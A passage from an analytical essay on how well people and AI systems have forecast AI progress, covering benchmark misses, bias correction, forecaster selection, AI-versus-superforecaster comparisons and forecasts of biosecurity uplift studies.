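He expected better selection among answers to help the most. Minerva answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, which raised its score by almost 17 points. A smaller version of Minerva produced a correct solution within 256 attempts for at least 68% of the problems, 25 points more than this voting method achieved. Researchers found a better selection method that added about 10 points, but the question's rules excluded it.

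Training on mathematics decreased, from the 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical text that Minerva's developers had used to 1.5 billion for the team behind the new record. Reasoning improved more than Steinhardt expected because the team trained the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, while he had mainly been thinking of better ways to use a finished model.

His total of 71% was nevertheless close to the actual score of 69.6%. If he had remembered the extra training data, he would have added about 2 points and missed by more. When several mistakes cancel out, fixing only one can make a forecast worse.

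The breakdown is partly guesswork. It adds up to 18 points, although the actual rise was 19.3. The 8 points for reasoning match the gain from a similar technique on an easier mathematics test, where scores rose from 74% to 82%. But the record-setting model's developers wrote that they meant this training step only to teach the model a format. Someone who already knows the total can easily choose plausible parts that add up to it.

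Steinhardt concluded that he should leave more room for "other" sources of improvement. To decide how much, a forecaster would have to look at how much her earlier lists left out, which amounts to a small bias correction.

A forecaster can know a cause without knowing how large its effect will be. ryan_greenblatt had thought an 8-hour time horizon possible by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. Companies did scale it up, but this didn't produce any very large jumps. Eight hours was 3.5 times the horizon first measured for GPT-5, or 2.2 times the 214 minutes that METR later measured on an expanded set of tasks.

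### Has progress itself accelerated?

If AI progress speeds up, even careful extrapolations will be too low. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the clearest evidence that it has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary language models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

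Extending the older trend to mid-September 2026 gives a score of about 145, some 20 points below GPT-6 Astra's 166. On that trend, scores would not reach 166 until around the end of 2029.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures of progress. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure's earlier results and checked how well the curves predicted later ones. Two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions for three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

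The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in recent training. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The speedup may be smaller in work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

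The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 for the index, five months before the first reasoning models, and to October 2024 for time horizons.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares how fast time horizons doubled on its original and expanded sets of tasks.

| Models included | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
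| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Time horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year at the long-run rate, but about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. In that case, a one-year forecast based on the long-run rate would be too low by a factor of almost five. Part of the difference between the two rates comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the doubling time also fell sharply on the original tasks.

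There is less evidence of a second acceleration in 2026. Epoch AI's reasoning-model trend, fitted to models released through June 2026, predicts a score of 165.8 for mid-September, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. *METR Time Horizons* estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months and included a scenario in which this returned to seven months by the end of 2026. In November it was still 3.6 months. Public measures therefore show fast but fairly steady progress since 2024, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities there had recently begun advancing about twice as fast. Public tests may miss the change because they are too easy. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the expanded tasks it used until November.

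### One jump or steady acceleration

Whether a forecaster should subtract her past bias depends partly on how progress accelerated. Suppose she forecasts one year ahead by extending the average pace of the past two years. If the pace jumps once, from 6 points a year to 14, the forecast she makes at the jump will be 8 points too low. The forecast she makes a year later will be 4 points too low, and the one she makes after two years will be right, because all her data will come from the faster period.

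If the pace instead keeps rising, her error doesn't go away. When the pace increases by *g* points per year every year, a forecast made *h* years ahead from the average pace of the past *w* years is too low by

½ × *g* × *h* × (*h* + *w*)

With *g* at 4, *h* at 1 and *w* at 2, her forecasts are 6 points too low every time. When she forecasts two years ahead, they are 16 points too low.

Under steady acceleration, λ (the share of the past bias that remains) stays at 1, and subtracting the past bias works. After a single jump, λ falls to zero as new data come in, and the same correction soon makes forecasts too high. Epoch AI's results favor a single jump, although several steadily steepening curves also fit individual measures well.

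When a single jump caused the error, forecasters can correct it by dropping data from before the jump. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024 and partly because of METR's new tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one.

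These changes can move a forecast date by about two years without any correction for past bias. If a milestone is 12 doublings away, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces the wait from 66 months to 48. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. The actual forecasting model is more complicated than this example.

### Repairing the 2025 forecasts

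The 2025 survey allows a rough comparison between correcting the causes of error and subtracting past bias. The table below corrects only the starting scores, on the assumption that respondents would have expected the same gains from the corrected scores.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Repaired forecast | Result | Miss before | Miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 84% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 3.0 |
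| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 82% | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | | | | 10.1 | 6.6 |

Correcting the starting scores cuts the average miss by about a third. Adding Hypermind's average 2022 error of 11.6 points to the forecasts would have reduced the miss only to 9.8 points, and adding the 24-point error from MATH and MMLU would have raised it to 14.5.

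The figure for SWE-bench Verified is the least certain. It assumes that the 138 people who answered before o3's announcement started from 55% and the 275 who answered afterward started from 71.7%. If everyone had started from 55%, the repair would raise the median to 95% and the average miss would be about 9.4 points. The FrontierMath figure stays the same because o3 didn't come out until April 2025, so respondents had no independent score to replace OpenAI's 24%.

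The comparison also unfairly favors repair because reviewers found the errors in the starting scores after the survey had closed. With enough possible causes to choose from, they could explain almost any miss. For a fair test, forecasters would have to choose their repairs before knowing the results and use the same ones on new questions.

Correcting the cause of an error has a lasting advantage over correcting its size, because checking the latest valid score helps any forecaster on any benchmark. Hypermind's 24-point error came from one group forecasting two tests, and there was little reason to expect a 24-point correction to suit different forecasters and tests three years later.

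But forecasters can correct the cause of an error only if they have identified it. Epoch AI offers no explanation for the 12.6-point miss on OSWorld, so this method can't reduce it. Subtracting past bias can reduce such errors even when nobody knows their cause, provided the cause persists.

### Counting the same error twice

A forecaster can use both methods, but she has to leave the errors she has already repaired out of the bias she subtracts. Suppose her old bias *B* consisted of *K* points from a cause she knows about and *U* points from causes she doesn't:

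*B* = *K* + *U*

After she repairs the known cause, only *U* remains. If she still subtracts all of *B*, her forecasts will be too high by *K*.

For Hypermind's second MMLU forecast, *B* was 13.9 points. The outdated starting score accounts for 6.7 of them, leaving 7.2. A forecaster with the same habits who now checks her starting scores should therefore correct for at most 7.2 points. More generally, she can redo her old forecasts with the mistake fixed, measure the remaining errors, and subtract some fraction of their average.

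Steinhardt's 2022 forecast shows how easily a forecaster can count the same error twice. His list of improvements and his trend extrapolation both gave 71% on MATH. He noted that he had underestimated progress before and should "potentially adjust upwards", though he didn't say by how much. He raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. But the Metaculus question told forecasters that the 2022 result had fallen well outside the earlier prediction intervals, so the crowd may already have raised its forecast in response to the same miss. The extra 2 points moved his forecast further from the result.

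The same problem can arise when two pieces of evidence share a source. The AI Futures Project's 65% grade for *AI 2027* depended partly on time horizons. Anyone who treats that grade and the faster doubling time as independent reasons for an earlier date therefore counts some of METR's measurements twice.

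## Choosing less biased forecasters and methods

Someone who only needs a forecast can replace a biased forecaster with other people, a simple rule or an AI system, instead of subtracting the bias or repairing its causes. They then don't have to guess how much of the old forecaster's bias remains. But the old forecaster's past errors don't show how biased the new source is, so they have to measure that from scratch.

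### Steinhardt's ranking

After the June 2023 results, Steinhardt ranked the forecasters of MATH and MMLU. He put the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly tied for first, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and lastly Hypermind's forecasters.

He could check Metaculus, Hypermind and himself against only two actual scores. The 2022 tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so its forecasts could not yet be checked against results. As a stand-in for the 2024 results, he used the Metaculus crowd's August 2023 forecast and calculated the probability it gave to a score above each group's 95th percentile. That probability should be about 5% if a group's 95th percentile is well calibrated.

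| Forecaster | Chance that MATH beats the 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast compared |

Metaculus forecasts therefore served as the standard for a ranking in which Metaculus also came first. They drew on a year's more information than the forecasts being judged, which made them a reasonable stand-in for the real outcomes, but any bias in them would have favored forecasters who shared it. The real outcomes later supported ranking the experts above the superforecasters, since the experts had given all four AI results a higher probability.

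A year earlier, Steinhardt had the opposite impression, that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. He based that impression on hallway conversations, whereas the 2023 ranking used written probabilities from people with a small financial incentive to be right. He guessed that the extra effort explained part of the difference, and that experts who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than those who don't. An office that asks a few AI researchers for their hunches shouldn't expect them to be as accurate as the tournament experts' forecasts.

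The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. But educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### Short and long timelines

Another way to avoid pessimistic forecasts is to pick people who expect powerful AI soon, though this may not improve accuracy. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. Epoch AI found their forecasts slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

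The early dates didn't help, partly because a person's timeline depends on both how fast they expect scores to rise and how much they think high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, much of whose disagreement is about what benchmarks reveal. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone can expect AI to pass every current test next year and still expect it to take decades to replace human workers.

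The survey also contained few real skeptics. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so most of the "late" group expected them in the 2030s. In 2025, AI progressed at about the pace the median respondent expected, so neither bold nor cautious forecasters had much of an advantage. The bold group might well have been more accurate in a year of faster progress.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on such questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100.

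### Simple rules

The easiest alternative to a forecaster is a simple rule. A no-change rule predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and a trend rule predicts that it will keep changing at its recent pace. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

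Benchmark scores change quickly, so the no-change rule does badly on them. For the four percentage-scored benchmarks in the 2025 survey, it would have missed by 40 points on average, compared with 10 for the median respondent. On the olympiad question, it would have predicted no gold medal.

A trend rule is a more serious candidate. It starts from the official records of July 2022 and adds Steinhardt's estimates of the past pace, about 35 points a year for MATH and 14.4 for MMLU. The table below applies both rules to the June 2023 benchmarks.

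| Method | MATH | MMLU | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19.1 |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 |
| Trend | 85% | 81.9% | 10.0 |
| Average of crowd and trend | 74.6% | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Actual result | 69.6% | 86.4% | |

Switching from the crowd to the trend rule would have removed the pessimism but left accuracy about the same. The rule's forecasts were too high by 5 points on average, whereas the crowd's were too low by 10. Averaging the two would have been more accurate than either, because their errors on MATH were in opposite directions.

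The same rule would have produced MMLU forecasts ranging from 77% to 97.5% with the other periods Steinhardt considered. It avoids a forecaster's pessimism only if she chooses the period before seeing the resulting forecast.

A trend rule also cannot anticipate a change of pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and benchmarks on a common scale, so trends can continue after individual tests saturate. A forecast made with this method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model.

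### What a median can and can't remove

Combining forecasts is more reliable than trying to pick the right group of forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median of the 2022 participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual's forecast, more than five times the accuracy gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

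To see what combining does to a bias, suppose *N* people forecast the same score. Each has the same bias *b* and scatter with variance σ², and any two people's scatter has a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their average forecast is

*b*² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

Only the last term shrinks as more people join. If *b* is 10 points, σ is 12 and ρ is 0.2, one person's typical error is 15.6 points. Averaging ten people's forecasts reduces it to 11.8, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 11.4. A median behaves much the same way.

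The 12.7% forecast for MATH already combined the forecasts of 60 to 70 people. Adding more people like them would have made it less noisy without raising it.

### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on forecasting events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It scores forecasts using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better.

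The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead by 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. The Institute announced likely parity in July, four months before its central estimate but well within the forecast's interval. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system, built by Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41) and ranked above them on the market questions.

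Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, from people working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and one earlier model's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994.

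*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters added to the price they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the unchanged price would have, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and their market score depends on only 57 questions. The copying objection therefore weakens both sides' claims.

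Another of Dominus's results matters more for forecasting AI progress. Without access to the market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index, barely above the 50 that anyone would get by always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1. These models lack the tools that the best systems use, but the gap suggests that models may forecast less well on questions that have no active market, which include many about AI capabilities years ahead.

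Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question last summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bot team by 20 points.

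This makes general parity, at least between the best teams, more believable than ForecastBench alone does. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind before these results came out. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he calls the two close and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

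He thinks the agents' great advantage is research, because in half an hour they can do analysis that would take him a week. An agent can also look up the latest valid score every time, which could prevent one common error in benchmark forecasts. But these overall results mix subjects as different as interest rates and football, so they can hide a bias on one subject, as the superforecasters' good overall record did on AI.

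### Do AI systems expect progress too late?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public, and scored the models on advances that appeared after their training data ended. All six tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. The median error for GPT-5.4 was 6.5 months.

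The test makes any forecaster look late because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose that 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a well-calibrated forecaster answers "five years" for all of them. After two years, about 20 will have arrived, after one year on average. Her forecasts for those 20 would be four years too late on average, even though she has no bias. Some of the models' lateness must come from this selection of advances, but the results can't show how much.

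Wu and colleagues also found that a rule that always predicted the average date of the events scored far better than any of the models. But nobody could have known that average in advance, so forecasters couldn't have used the rule.

The models dated AI advances better than those in most other fields. The scoring formula gives 1 for the right month and falls as the error grows:

score = *e*^(−0.1 × months of error)

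The average score was 0.481 for AI, equivalent to being about 7 months off every time. For chemistry it was 0.198, equivalent to about 16 months.

People scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54 on 100 AI-related events when both had the same background material. The people answered after the events had happened, so hindsight may have helped them, although they were told to skip any events they recognized. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

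Wu and colleagues wrote some questions before the outcomes existed. In April 2026, when the record on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, they asked models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is a fairer test, but it is only one question, and the first questions to resolve will tend to be those on which progress was fast.

### Biases learned from people

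AI systems learn from human writing, so they may pick up human biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with those of the Metaculus crowd. On technology questions, the models overestimated the probability of "yes" by about 25 percentage points on average. The crowd had shown the same 25-point bias before ChatGPT came out. Across five subjects, the sizes of the models' and the crowd's biases had a correlation of 0.87, but with so few subjects this is borderline evidence (p = 0.053).

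On technology questions, "yes" usually means that something new happens, so this bias is presumably toward expecting too much progress, the opposite of the error on benchmarks. After ChatGPT's release, the crowd's bias on technology changed to −8 points, which makes λ, the remaining share of the bias, about −0.3. If the change is real, the models still had a bias that people had lost, but the −8 figure comes from only eight questions.

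Asking several AI models adds less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models. By the formula for effective *n*, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a typical correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. These were older models, so the exact figures may be different for newer ones.

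### Why last round's winner disappoints

Suppose an office wants forecasts that don't underestimate AI, and compares ten groups that have each forecast four benchmarks. All ten have the same true bias of +10 points, and the errors on individual benchmarks scatter around it with a standard deviation of 12. The average of four independent errors then has a standard deviation of 6. Among ten such averages, the lowest is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

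10 − 1.54 × 6 = 0.8

The winning group looks almost unbiased only because it was lucky. When the office hires it, the group's next forecasts will be 10 points too low on average.

Real groups differ in bias. If their true biases have a standard deviation of 3 points around the average of 10, choosing the group that scored best helps somewhat, and it helps more when the groups are scored on more questions.

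| Independent questions per group | Winner's measured bias | Winner's expected bias next time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.3 | +7.9 |
| 40 | +4.5 | +6.1 |

With four questions, the switch appears to remove the whole bias but really removes about 2 points of it.

In one example from ForecastBench, Dominus set aside the 437 entries that were significantly worse than the market price on an uncorrected test, which left 90. If none of the 90 had a real advantage over the price, about two would still seem to beat it by chance. Two did stand out, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters. Others had singled out both before this analysis, so luck alone is a less likely explanation than it would be for two entries first noticed in these results.

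Scoring forecasters on more benchmarks doesn't help identify the better one when a single surprise affects all the benchmarks. For example, one forecaster might always expect scores to rise by 40 points a year, and another might always expect 20. If ten benchmarks all rise by about 38 points one year, the first forecaster will be closer on all ten, but she will be further off on all ten if they rise by 22 the next year. Her success in the first year is only one piece of evidence about the pace of progress, and weak evidence about her skill.

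The 2022 tournament ranked experts above superforecasters on AI, but that ranking may already be out of date. By spring 2026, the two groups' median time-horizon forecasts were almost identical, so an office that had switched to the experts would have gained nothing on that question. Both forecasts looked too low within weeks.

Track records, if there are enough of them, can show which forecasters are good. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2011–2015 tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which systematic scoring identified people and methods that substantially outperformed baselines. They recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Extending such methods to questions with much longer horizons remains an open problem.

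### When to switch, average or adjust

A user with two sources can keep the better one or average them. Suppose the worse source's typical error is *r* times the better one's, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. A simple average beats the better source if

*r* < √(ρ² + 3) − ρ

| Correlation between the two sources' errors | The average wins if the worse source's typical error is less than |
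|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times the better one's |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 1.1 times |

The correlation between sources' errors here has to include any bias they share, so it will be high for two groups that both underestimate AI, even if they work separately. Averaging is most useful when the sources reason differently. In June 2023, the trend rule's typical error was only 1.1 times the Hypermind crowd's, and the two erred in opposite directions on MATH, so they were good candidates for averaging.

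Switching makes sense when one source is much worse than another. In 2025 the no-change rule's typical error was more than three times the median respondent's, so including it would have made the forecast worse. Large crowds can also contain many weak forecasters. Metaculus' team of ten top bots almost tied with the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind. Before an office drops a source altogether, the better source should have stayed ahead through years of both fast and slow progress, on the kind of question the office needs answered.

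Adjustment corrects the bias that remains when every available source errs in the same direction. It suits a source that doesn't learn between forecasts, such as an AI model with fixed weights and instructions. Such a model has no information about its past errors unless someone supplies it, so λ may stay close to 1, as it does for a weather simulation. If the model's predicted dates for AI milestones had been four months too late across many questions written in advance, it would be reasonable to subtract four months from its next one. After an upgrade, its users would have to measure the bias again.

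Someone who averages forecasts from several sources should base the correction on the average's past error, not on the error of one source. In June 2023, the Hypermind crowd's forecasts were too low by 9.7 points on average, but the average of the crowd and trend forecasts was too low by only 2.1. Adding 9.7 points to that average would have made it 7.6 points too high.

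## Forecasts of hazardous capability thresholds

Correcting a hazard forecast for past bias makes sense only if forecasters misjudge hazards the way they misjudge benchmarks. Few forecasts of hazardous capability thresholds have resolved, but two in biology allow a first check. AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test more than five years earlier than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory far less than they had predicted.

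### The virology test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. They described thirteen capabilities AI might gain, and asked both groups when each would arrive and how it would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

One of the thirteen milestones was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems that come up in virology experiments. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this only after 2030. The researchers then tested five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*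 reports that AI had probably passed another of the milestones too, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

This error resembles the one in the 2021 MATH forecasts, but part of it may come from overestimating human performance. Respondents were predicting when AI would outscore a human team whose score the researchers had not yet measured. Anyone who expected a top team to get nearly everything right would have given a late date, even with a perfect forecast of AI's score.

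Much of the error also came from misjudging how capable AI already was. AI reached the milestone within months of the survey, so it was probably already close when respondents answered, and their views on how fast it would improve could have added little to the error. Showing respondents how current models did on the test might have removed most of the error, just as an up-to-date starting score improves a benchmark forecast.

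### Correcting the virology date

To test whether a correction based on benchmarks would have given a better date, suppose respondents answered at the start of 2025 and their median forecast was the end of 2030, the earliest date that fits "after 2030". They would have expected a wait of six years.

The Hypermind crowd's MATH forecast supplies a bias to subtract, which was about three years, or a pace multiplier of 4.5. The size of the correction depends on λ, here the share of the MATH bias that the virology forecast still contained. A correction in years subtracts 3λ. A correction by pace multiplier can use the same share as an exponent:

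corrected wait = 6 years / 4.5^λ

The last column below gives the chance that AI matches the virologists within one year, using the pace multiplier and assuming the chance is the same every month.

| Remaining share of the bias (λ) | Median after subtracting years | Median after dividing the wait | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Mid-2032 | September 2037 | 5% |
| 0 | December 2030 | December 2030 | 11% |
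| 0.25 | March 2030 | February 2029 | 15% |
| 0.5 | June 2029 | October 2027 | 22% |
| 1 | December 2027 | April 2026 | 41% |
| 2 | January 2025 | April 2025 | 90% |

Removing the whole MATH bias still leaves the median at least a year too late. Both methods reach the right date only if λ is about 2. Forecasters would then have to be far more biased about virology than about MATH, the worst benchmark miss on record, and nobody would have assumed that in advance. The multiplier of 1.2 from the 2025 AI Digest survey would have moved the date only to December 2029.

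A correction would still have helped anyone planning for a possible early date. Without it, April 2025 falls at about the 3rd percentile of the forecast distribution. With λ at 1, it falls at about the 14th, which is early but not very surprising. An office that acts when the chance of a hazard within a year passes 20% would have acted on the forecast with λ at 0.5, even though that forecast's median was still in 2027.

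Using the virology miss to correct the next hazard forecast is much riskier. The forecast was six years and the actual wait was three and a half months, which gives a multiplier of about 20 and would turn a ten-year forecast into six months. The wait was so short that the multiplier would have been only about 11 if OpenAI had released o3 three months later.

### Novices in the laboratory

A high score on a written test doesn't mean that an AI model can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of such help that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters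 off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and the scientists who judged their work didn't know which participants had AI. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

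The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The medians come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, and the ratios are calculated from those medians.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
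| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The 15 most accurate forecasters included 10 superforecasters, 5 biosecurity experts and none of the 17 virologists. The groups are small, so the differences between them are noisy, though resampling the forecasters preserved the ranking more than three quarters of the time.

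That ranking is the reverse of the one for AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. Superforecasters tend to expect less, which made them less accurate on benchmarks but more accurate on the laboratory trial, as it had on carbon capture. Anyone who chose forecasters by their benchmark record would have chosen the less accurate group for the trial.

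Correcting the forecasts for benchmark bias would also have made them less accurate. Adding Hypermind's 24-point underestimate on MATH and MMLU to the 27% forecast gives 51%, ten times the actual rate. Relative to that underestimate, λ for the trial is about −0.9.

### How much of the miss was about AI?

The forecast of 27% was 5.2 times the actual rate, for two reasons. Forecasters expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI, which was 1.8 times the actual 6.6%. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.3, but the observed ratio was 0.8, which adds a further factor of about 2.9.

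Much of the forecasting error therefore came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners. Hong and colleagues made the same mistake when planning the trial. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, which was even further off than the median forecast.

One reason may be that success required completing three separate tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, a 27% chance of completing all three would require about a 65% chance on each. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the AI group's success rates as 69%, 16% and 18%. Forecasters could have been about right on the easiest task and still been far too high on all three together.

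The part of the error that concerns AI is less certain than it looks, because the trial had so few successes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The forecast does much worse in percentage points. It implied a gain of 15 points, which is outside the rough 95% interval of −9 to +6 for the difference.

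Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, closer to that estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0. The virologists may have been the most accurate about how much AI would help but the least accurate about how well a beginner would do without it.

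Past forecasts of experiments, including experiments that didn't involve AI, would be a better basis for correcting this kind of forecast. Hong and colleagues cite research finding that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. Someone forecasting the next trial should therefore probably lower her estimate, even if she raises her forecasts of benchmark scores.

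### After the forecasters saw the results

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results and each other's forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the outcome of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Those forecasts depend very heavily on four successful participants. A success rate of 4 in 77 has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%, before allowing for better models. Half of the forecasters predicted a rate between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. In another group of 77 people, the rate would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded, and the chance of that is less than one in five even if the true rate is 7%.

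Newer evidence suggests that 7% is too low for current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviews participants' conversations with the AI models, attributes the low success rate partly to bad advice from the models, not just to participants' inexperience with laboratory work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

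Active Site intends to repeat the trial. If the next result is well above 7%, the forecasters will have switched from expecting too much to expecting too little after a single result. The FrontierMath forecasters similarly overreacted to o3, but in the opposite direction. However, better advice from AI models may not raise the result much. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

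The forecasters changed their views on the danger itself much less. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the results. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Earlier, they had given a median estimate of 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it.

The laboratory survey's original median of 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the virology study, where the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had matched the team by the time of the laboratory survey, yet the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys involved different groups and defined the outbreak slightly differently. Some forecasters may not have heard about o3's result, or they may have taken the test less seriously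 once AI had passed it. Either way, someone who had correctly predicted when AI would pass the test and then used the 1.5% figure would have given a risk estimate five times the later group's.

### OpenAI's risk levels

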